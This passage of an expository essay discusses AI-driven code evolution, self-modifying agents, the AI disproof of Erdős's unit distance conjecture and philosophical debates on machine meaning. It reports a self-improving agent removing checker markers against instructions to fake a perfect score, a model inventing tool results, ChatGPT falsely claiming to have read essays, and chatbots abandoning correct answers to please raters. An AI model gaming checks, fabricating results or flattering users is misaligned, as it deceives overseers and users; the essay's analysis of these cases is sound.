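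The team also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known construction on about 75 percent of them and beat it on about 20 percent. Some of the gains were tiny. In 11 dimensions, for example, it raised the record for how many equal balls can touch a central one from 592 to 593. The computer scientist Ernest Davis counts 13 mathematical problems on which AlphaEvolve succeeded, compared with four for FunSearch.

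At Google, AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in data centres. Suppose a job would take up a share c of a machine's free processor capacity and a share m of its free memory. The machine's score for that job is

−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and the job generally goes to the machine with the highest score. If c and m are both 0.5, the score is −3. If c is 0.2 and m is 0.8, it is −5.25, because the job would leave plenty of processor capacity with little memory to go with it. Google measured the effect after adopting the rule and found that it recovered an average of 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources. AlphaEvolve also sped up an important calculation in the training of Gemini, the family of models that AlphaEvolve itself uses, by 23 percent. This cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent.

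Novikov and colleagues ran their own tests of AlphaEvolve with some of its parts removed. Results were clearly worse when they gave the model the same starting program every time, left out the background information or used only a small model.

### Does the evolution help?

A search can make thousands of proposals and keep the best without evolving anything. Comparing such a search with evolution is fair only if both methods have the same budget, and many researchers have not made that comparison. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit of 27 self-evolving systems for recommendation and ranking, none of which had been compared with a random search on the same budget.

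Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared code evolution with two simpler methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, spending $20 per method on each problem. AlphaEvolve's code is not public, so they used a similar system called ShinkaEvolve. Asking a language model for independent programs and keeping the best did at least as well as ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems. Also showing the model random earlier programs that had run successfully did at least as well on six. But none of these methods got past 438 on the touching-balls problem, far below AlphaEvolve's 593. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) found both simple methods worse than evolution on the three kinds of task it examined.

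A later comparison, *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026), explains some of the disagreement. The researchers gave several methods the same amount of text to read and write on each of 40 programming contest problems. "Refinement" here means revising one program at a time using its test results, and starting afresh after six attempts.

| Method | Programs tested per problem | Contest rating |
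|---|---|---|
| ShinkaEvolve, in their version | 27 | 1402 |
| Independent programs, best one kept | 96 | 1426 |
| Refinement | 54 | 1560 |

ShinkaEvolve puts several archived programs in each prompt, so each proposal uses a lot of the budget. Independent sampling uses little per proposal but never builds on earlier programs. Refinement did best, though it is a very simple kind of evolution. It varies a program, keeps the better version and repeats, like Dawkins's Weasel program. The comparison therefore counts against large archives, at least on this budget, but supports cumulative selection.

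The best strategy can change with the budget. In *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), Oved, Pony and colleagues found a task on which the strategy that looked worst with one starting program was the best with forty. In *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), a study of control programs for mobile networks, evolution kept improving over 64 proposals, while repeated prompting gained little after the first few. The wording of the prompt also matters. In *Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares using Language Models* (2026), runs with a "naive" prompt never improved on the starting program, but every other method did so substantially.

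*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examines the changes made in 121 runs. The most common kind was adjusting numbers. In a typical run, about 30 percent of the added lines were exact copies of lines deleted earlier. The researchers also took 15 programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and tuned only their numbers, with 24 trials each. In 13 cases, this matched or beat the best program of the whole run. An ordinary tuning procedure could therefore have made much of the late progress.

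The best programs were also typically only four to six changes away from the starting program, far fewer than it took to evolve EQU in Avida. A language model can rewrite a whole algorithm in one step. When the researchers repeated the prompts that had led to breakthroughs, the model almost never wrote the same program again. But the new programs nearly always ran, and they typically recovered about three quarters of the original score. The model's proposals are random in their details, but the prompt and the model's training make good ones likely.

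### The evaluator and the formulation

A search needs an evaluator to choose between programs, so Xu and colleagues kept the evaluator but withheld its individual test results and error messages from the model. The model then fully repaired a partly failing program on the next attempt 36 percent of the time, down from 52 percent, although the final scores were not clearly different.

How people formulate a problem can matter far more than which search method they use. AlphaEvolve lowered one bound in mathematical analysis from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and the methods that Gideoni and colleagues tested all reached 0.3521 too. When the researchers rewrote the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions, every method reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's original one.

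In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems and noted that a good formulation, or a mention of a relevant theorem, could decide whether the search improved a bound or got stuck. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would guide it to valid solutions. These experts often had to see some failed attempts before they could say what they wanted, although the slogan in AlphaEvolve's documentation is that a human defines "What?" and AlphaEvolve figures out "How?"

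### Agents that rewrite their own code

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the evolved program itself proposes the next change, unlike in FunSearch and AlphaEvolve. The system is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical Gödel machine, which would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead.

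The evolving program is a coding agent, which is a language model plus ordinary code that gives it tools and instructions. The first agent could only run commands and view or overwrite files. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The agent examines records of its own performance, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. If the new agent can still edit code, the system scores it on a set of programming tasks and adds it to the archive.

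Over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench, a test of repairing existing Python software. In a separate run on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The agents had learned to view selected lines of a file and replace particular passages. They also made several attempts at a task and had a language model choose the best one.

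Measuring the gain on the same tasks used to pick the best of 80 agents would exaggerate it, because some agents do well by luck. Tests not used in the selection are better evidence. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score. When the researchers replaced its language model with a newer one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5 percent on SWE-bench, compared with 19 percent for the first agent with the same model.

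The researchers also tried a version in which the original agent made all the changes. Its progress soon tapered off, which suggests that the evolved agents were better at improving agents. Lenat's EURISKO could also rewrite its own control procedure, but this always caused bugs. The Darwin Gödel Machine can recover from bad changes because it keeps earlier agents and can return to them. Two ancestors of its best agent had scored lower than their parents.

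Much of the system stayed fixed. The agents could not change the language model, the tests, the archive or the rule for picking parents. Later systems have loosened or improved some of these parts:

- The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges agents partly by how well their descendants do, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026).
- *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) has agents compare several attempts at the same task before editing their code, instead of looking at a single failure.
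- *Hyperagents* (2026) makes the procedure for producing modifications part of the code that an agent can modify.

*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites later scores of up to 78.3 percent on 60 SWE-bench tasks. The systems used different language models, so we can't tell from their scores how much the searches themselves improved.

### A perfect score for the wrong reason

Zhang and colleagues also used the Darwin Gödel Machine to address a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the language model it ran on. When given very long inputs, the model sometimes wrote out a made-up command and result, such as a report that all tests had passed, without running anything. The researchers made the agent's code log a special marker whenever it really used a tool. When the model invented tool use, it tended to copy these markers into its own text, where a checking program looked for them.

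One agent got a perfect score of 2 after only two modifications. It had removed the markers from the log, despite instructions not to change them, so the checker had nothing to find, but the model could still invent results. Another agent scored 1.67 without removing the markers, partly by deleting invented tool use from the output. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they found that agents gamed the check more often when they could see the code.

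Searches can also exploit a score without breaking any instruction. Pelleriti and colleagues found that, on one contest problem, ShinkaEvolve improved its result on the public tests while its rating on the hidden tests fell by 1,610 points. Layzell's evolved radio scored well as an oscillator for a similar reason. In all these cases, selection favoured whatever raised the score, whether or not people wanted it.

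### Who supplied the result?

| Part | FunSearch and AlphaEvolve | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Problem and score | The user | The researchers, mostly using existing tests |
| Starting program | The user | The researchers |
| Proposed changes | A language model trained on human writing | A language model, using tools that earlier agents wrote |
| Rules for selection | The system's designers | The system's designers |
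| Final program | The search | The search |

O2 is easier to defend here than against Koza's circuits. Random crossover uses no knowledge of electronics, but a language model was trained on a great deal of human code. The noise and penalties in the program that found the 48-multiplication method are standard machine learning techniques. Deutsch asked where the knowledge in an evolved program comes from, and in these searches much of it clearly comes from people.

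But O2 credits the designer, and most of that knowledge came from programmers who had no part in AlphaEvolve. None of them had written down the 512-point cap set or the 48-multiplication method either. Like Campbell's patented filter, these results were new arrangements of known parts. The users deserve credit for the aim and often for a good formulation, which may be most of the work, but they did not supply the solution.

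The agent that removed the markers is an especially hard case for O2. The researchers had not thought of the trick as a solution, and their instructions ruled it out. They may be responsible for the result because they wrote the score that rewarded it, but that is different from supplying the idea.

The one-hour standard that no evolved program had met by 2018 comes from a review by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The review covered only programs evolved from scratch without human help. None of the systems described here meets that condition, because they start with human-written code and their language models learned from much more of it. FunSearch's trial of random mutation fits his finding, since it stalled even inside a hand-written program.

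However, evolutionary searches that use language models now work on programs far longer than the ones he reviewed, mainly because the language model can write long programs itself. In the contest experiment by Xu and colleagues, the model wrote a complete program in a single call, without any evolution, and selection and revision then improved its programs.

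## Language models that settle open problems: whose intelligence, and whose meaning?

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve gave their language models a program to improve and a score for every attempt. In May 2026 a language model at OpenAI was given a famous geometry problem, without a starting program or scores, and wrote a proof that settled it. Nobody at OpenAI had known the answer, and most experts had believed the opposite. The case tests premise O3, that an ability belongs to whoever supplied what it follows from. It also raises the question of whether a model that learned from human writing has any meanings of its own.

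### Points one unit apart

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a row give eight such pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives 12. A large square grid gives nearly 2n.

Erdős did better by shrinking the grid. If neighbouring points are 1/5 of a unit apart, each point is one unit from the points five steps along its row or column, and from the points three steps along one axis and four along the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². A point away from the edge then has 12 partners instead of four, so a large grid has nearly 6n pairs. If a unit is √1105 steps long, such a point has 32 partners, because 1105 is a sum of two squares in four ways (4² + 33², 9² + 32², 12² + 31² and 23² + 24²).

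Erdős reached about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a constant, by choosing the spacing carefully as n grew. Since log log n grows without limit, though very slowly, the exponent approaches 1. He conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount, and he later offered $500 for a proof or disproof. The best upper limit, about n^(4/3), dates from 1984.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that its model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, some arrangement has at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero.

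### How the construction works

Erdős's grid consists of the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. The prime 5 splits into two factors there, (2 + i)(2 − i). Dividing one by the other gives (3 + 4i)/5, a number of length 1, so two points that differ by it are one unit apart. Each further prime that splits gives another choice of factor and so more numbers of length 1. But using more primes makes the unit longer in grid steps, so the grid has to be bigger, which cancels nearly all the gain.

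Erdős added primes while keeping the same number system. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) explain in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* that the model instead changed the number system and used a fixed set of primes. If f is the size of a number system, with f = 1 for the Gaussian integers, then in a suitable system a single ordinary prime such as 101 splits into f pairs of factors, so the number of choices grows exponentially with f.

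The numbers in such a system form a regular lattice in a space of 2f dimensions. The construction takes the lattice points in a bounded region and keeps only two of their 2f coordinates, which flattens them onto the plane. The special numbers have length 1 in every such pair of coordinates, so points that differ by one of them stay one unit apart. The region holds at most C^f points and yields at least ½(gC)^f pairs, where C and g are constants above 1. Therefore

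pairs ≥ ½ (gC)^f ≥ ½ n^(1 + log g / log C)

If C were 1,000 and g were 2, the exponent would be about 1.1. The number of points and the number of partners per point both grow exponentially in f, so the number of partners per point is at least a fixed power of the number of points.

The hard part is finding ever larger systems for which g stays above 1. In most sequences of systems, the lattice gets too sparse as f grows. Existing theorems by Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich already guaranteed sequences in which this doesn't happen. The first explicit exponent exceeded 1 by only about 6 × 10^−38, but Will Sawin, one of the mathematicians who studied the proof, soon raised the excess to 0.014.

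### What people supplied

OpenAI's model was a general-purpose reasoning model, not trained specifically for mathematics, which the company tried on a collection of Erdős's problems. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the team asked it whether Erdős was right, and it produced hundreds of pages of reasoning. The question included no instruction to look for a counterexample. Outside experts have seen only an edited version of the reasoning, in which the model spent most of its effort trying to disprove the conjecture.

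People then used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to improve the exposition, and nine outside mathematicians wrote a shorter proof. Sawin noticed, for example, that one prime was enough where the model had used many. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls the result AI-assisted for other reasons, while Computational Complexity's *Two Erdős Problems on Points in the Plane and AI* (2026) calls it "AI-generated", which seems right because the model's original proof was already valid.

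Two OpenAI researchers checked the proof first, then the outside mathematicians did, and computers have since checked it too. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a version of 14,831 lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step, and a separate version of roughly 33,000 lines. Both assume the same two older theorems without proving them.

Unlike in an earlier case, the model could not have found the answer in its training text, because there was no earlier solution. Live Science's *OpenAI's internal AI model just solved an 80-year-old math problem* recounts that earlier case. In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of Erdős's problems, and one of the staff withdrew the announcement after experts pointed out that people had already solved those problems.

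Many of the proof's ingredients already existed, though. Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had built sequences of number systems with even stronger properties than the proof needs. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had produced special numbers from split primes in a similar way. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, complained that the model's paper did not properly credit such work. The model added the idea of letting the size of the number system grow in this problem, and the calculations that made the idea work.

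### Why experts had missed it

Sawin gives a good technical reason. The natural way to generalize Erdős's grid is to pick one larger number system and take more and more points from it. That gives essentially Erdős's bound again, whichever system one picks, so nothing suggests that a sequence of systems would do better. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using systems that varied but did not grow. He had thought of letting them grow, but considered it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

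Wood believes the same experts would have found the counterexample if they had spent as much time looking for one as they spent on the model's proof, but they had no particular reason to look. Daniel Litt, who also checked the proof, told Scientific American that the model had been lucky to find a case where experts "tried and missed something". If it was lucky, the luck was probably in getting a problem it could solve rather than in the attempt itself. OpenAI ran the problem again with varying amounts of computing, and *OpenAI Model Autonomously Solves 80-Year-Old Geometry Conjecture* (2026), a short summary of the announcement, gives a success rate of up to 48 percent.

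Timothy Gowers suggests a way to measure how hard a proof is to find. Suppose the shortest hint that would let an expert work out the proof in time t is k bits long. Without the hint, the expert could try every possible hint of that length, so the difficulty is roughly 2^k + t. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, this measure includes the work of searching for the proof.

Gowers's first hint for this proof would be "look for a counterexample", and his second would be to generalize the known one. Sawin thought a third hint would help a lot, which was to use number systems of increasing size but keep the primes small. Gowers guesses that the full list of hints is fairly short, and that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's 2011 proof of a related theorem would have needed a longer one. He had been relieved that the model had disproved the conjecture, because he could imagine a machine stumbling on a counterexample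 without deep insight. But he expected AI to soon solve many problems that nobody could dismiss as easier than they had looked.

### The results that followed

That expectation came true within months. On 6 October OpenAI released solutions or partial solutions to 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had given a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that only 21 percent of these results are counterexamples, and puts the average cost of a result very roughly at $100 to $1,000 of computing. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the six months to December, more than between 1992 and 2025. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. So Gowers's reason for relief no longer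 applies.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that many consider the most famous problem in mathematics. This proof is a less clear case for the origin argument than the unit distance proof, because a mathematician took part. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a list of open problems, counts a problem as "solved by AI" only if the core ideas are unambiguously the AI's. It withheld the label in one case because an author said it would be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and AI contributions.

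The October proofs also reused known ideas. Roman Sauer's favourite trick is to replace a geometric space with an object from a different branch of mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he reports finding it in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He calls the solutions "deeply creative" and says he was stunned. In his blog post *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects mathematicians to do "all sorts of new things" with the clever ideas in the papers once they understand them.

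Models are much weaker at some other kinds of research. Epoch AI has been testing them on its staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and judging the results by the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models scored 65 percent on average in October. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for an employee on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

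Bloom and Tsimerman, by contrast, were impressed by how long the model could persevere with an unpromising approach instead of relying on a first attempt. The difference probably comes from the tasks. An open mathematical problem has exact criteria for a solution, and a wrong proof usually fails at a particular step, so a model can detect the error and try again. A research plan can be dull without containing any such error. Reusing ideas is also less of a handicap in mathematics, where a new combination of old theorems may be enough to solve a problem.

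### Can a program know more than its makers?

Lovelace said the engine could do only what we know how to order it to do, but nobody knew how to order a disproof of Erdős's conjecture. If the model's makers are the people at OpenAI who designed and trained it, then the model went beyond what they knew, and any version of the origin argument that implies otherwise is false.

A defender of this argument can count everyone whose writing went into the training text as a maker, including Hajir, Maire, Ramakrishna and Sauer. This makes the argument more plausible, because these people supplied much of what the proofs depend on. But they did not supply the results. Sauer invented the trick without knowing that it would settle those two problems. Wood may be right that experts could have found the counterexample, but they had not found it.

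The same standard would deny Erdős credit for his own construction. Mathematicians credit him with seeing that the Gaussian integers, and the rule for which primes split in them, would give many equal distances, though others had discovered both. Computational Complexity observes that the line between combining known ideas and finding new ones is "very thin", for people as well as machines.

In one respect the skill belongs more clearly to this program than to Koza's evolved filters, which could not design anything. Training produced a model, which then solved problems that were not used in designing it.

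People still chose the problems. Litt points out that a mathematician usually picks a few questions out of curiosity and tries to understand them deeply, whereas the best autonomous results have come from running models on long lists of problems. As with Samuel's program, it is easier to argue that people supplied the aim than that they supplied the skill.

### Neither written nor evolved

Lenat wrote AM's rules by hand, and Koza's programs came from random variation and selection. A language model instead gets its parameters from training. People write the architecture, which is the form of the network, and the objective, which defines what training should improve.

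Goldstein and Levinstein illustrate the first stage with the opening of *Anna Karenina*. The model reads "Happy families are all alike; every unhappy family is unhappy in its own" and gives every possible next word a probability. The penalty L is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the word that actually follows, "way". A probability of 1/4 costs 2 bits, and a probability of 1/2 costs only 1. Training then adjusts each parameter w:

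w(new) = w(old) − η × ∂L/∂w

The last term measures how steeply the penalty rises as w increases, and η is a small number that controls the size of the step. So the computer calculates which way to move each of billions of parameters and moves them all at once. This method produces no offspring and makes no random changes for a test to weed out. Samuel's use of delta to correct his weights is a closer ancestor of it than genetic programming is.

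The next stage is more like selection. The model writes various answers, people or other models rate them, and training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. Some developers also reward answers that pass an automatic check. In both cases the model first makes its own varied attempts, and which tendencies survive depends on the results. Philosophers who count learning by reward as a kind of selection have good reason to include this training.

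### What makes a chatbot's sentence true?

Suppose someone asks Anthropic's chatbot Claude for the capital of Spain, and it answers "Madrid is the capital of Spain." Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, argue that this is a true English sentence with its ordinary meaning. They think social conventions give the sentence that meaning, and that the chatbot needs no mind or intention for this.

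Their opponents follow a tradition, associated with the philosopher Paul Grice, in which words are meaningful only if someone uses them intending to communicate. A chatbot probably has no such intention. Its designers can't easily supply one, because the chatbot can produce the sentence without anyone at Anthropic ever having thought about Madrid. The two sides disagree about whether each use of a sentence needs an intention behind it.

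Stone and Stojnić have the stronger argument, because we could not describe what chatbots get wrong if their words meant nothing. They discuss a conversation in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose among her essays. It praised them, claimed to have read "every word" and quoted lines that she had not written. ChatGPT had not retrieved the essays, so its claim to have read them was false, and it could be false only because it meant something.

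This shows that neither the designer nor the operator has to supply the meaning of each output. A reader who took "Madrid" to mean Lisbon would be wrong. But this doesn't refute M3, the premise that only people supply meaning, because people made the conventions of English. Stone and Stojnić leave aside whether Claude itself means anything by the sentence, the question that matters for M4, the premise that a system with only borrowed meanings is not intelligent in its own right.

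### A board inside a network

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) look for meaning in a language model's internal activity instead of its text. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small language model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The training data included neither the board nor the rules, yet the model learned to produce mostly legal moves.

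The researchers trained a separate program, called a probe, to predict from the network's activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7 percent of the time. This result alone proves little, because the activity might record only the list of moves, from which the probe could have learned to compute the board. So the researchers edited the activity that seemed to represent a square and checked which next moves the network predicted. The predictions changed to fit the altered board, which means that the network itself was using this record of the board.

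Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet five conditions that philosophers have placed on representation. They say the models' internal states carry information, affect behaviour, support familiar patterns of reasoning, share the structure of what they represent, and result from a process like selection. Goldstein and Levinstein take no firm position on whether the models also have beliefs and desires, because it is unclear whether the models' behaviour is stable enough to count as pursuing goals.

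The first four conditions can leave open what a network represents. A network trained on lists of moves from noughts and crosses, or from the equivalent number game, could develop a record with nine places that fits numbers and squares equally well. The record's structure couldn't settle which it was about, but its history might, because the lists came from people playing one game and not the other. So Goldstein and Levinstein's case against M3 depends heavily on the fifth condition.

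### Feedback and the world

On a selection theory, a state can mean Madrid only if Madrid itself affected the training. When a model was trained on text, Madrid affected the training only indirectly, through the people who wrote about it, most of whom it had affected. The training rewarded the model for matching what they wrote. If most of them had made the same mistake about Spain, the model would have scored better by repeating it.

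Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, think that some models nevertheless have states with meanings of their own. They start from a puzzle by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who asked whether anyone could learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary alone, since every definition leads only to more symbols. They distinguish five things that people call "grounding", such as links to the senses and links between words. They think the essential one is reference, the connection between an internal state and what it is about.

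Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training on human feedback can connect a model's words to the world, because it gives the model the right kind of causal history with it. For example, a rater who knows that Madrid is the capital of Spain marks down the answer "Barcelona", so facts about Spain, and not just facts about text, help to shape the model's parameters. On this view, a camera or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for the connection. This goes against the robot reply to Searle, in which the camera was supposed to provide it. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that such a model understands anything.

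One problem with relying on raters is that they reward what they like. Stone and Stojnić describe research in which chatbots gave up correct answers when users challenged them, apparently because raters often prefer agreement. A state that survived such training might mean "this is true" or "the rater will approve of this". By Neander's method, which is based on what the system could actually detect, the second reading is more likely. By Millikan's, which is based on what made the ratings high, the second reading would also be right for many answers. An automatic proof check avoids this problem because its result doesn't depend on what anyone likes.

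The other problem is that raters have purposes, so the meanings they select may only be borrowed. A rater who keeps the answers she considers true is like the Pepsi franchise that chose the coin tester. An automatic check raises the same dispute as a fitness function. But if human guidance always makes meaning borrowed, then a child who learns "Madrid" from a teacher's corrections has only a borrowed meaning for the word. A critic would have to reply that the child already had thoughts of its own for the teaching to build on, and that the model did not.

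### Derived aboutness, or no distinction

*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) argues that the aboutness of a model's outputs is derived. The way a model produces text gives this view some support. The network assigns probabilities to possible next words, a simple procedure draws one of them, and the process repeats. Nothing in the draw depends on what the word stands for, but the network computes the probabilities before the draw, and they may depend on it. Othello-GPT's probabilities, for example, depended on its record of the board. The disagreement with Coelho Mollo and Millière is over M3: whether training can connect such a record to the world, or whether the connection always runs through the people who wrote and rated the text.

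Lerchner's mapmaker argument would support the sceptics here only if it applied to reference as well as experience. He grants that a robot's sensors can solve the problem of reference, but a model without sensors has only text and feedback to solve it with.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) tries to define intelligence without distinguishing derived from original meaning, so its disagreement with *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* is over M4. If intelligence is a measurable quantity of what a system does, the unit distance proof counts in the model's favour regardless of who gave the words "point" and "distance" their meaning. Those who accept M4 then have to explain what the model would have done differently if its meanings had been its own, since the proof would have been no more valid. But a definition can't show that original meaning is an illusion or that it doesn't matter.
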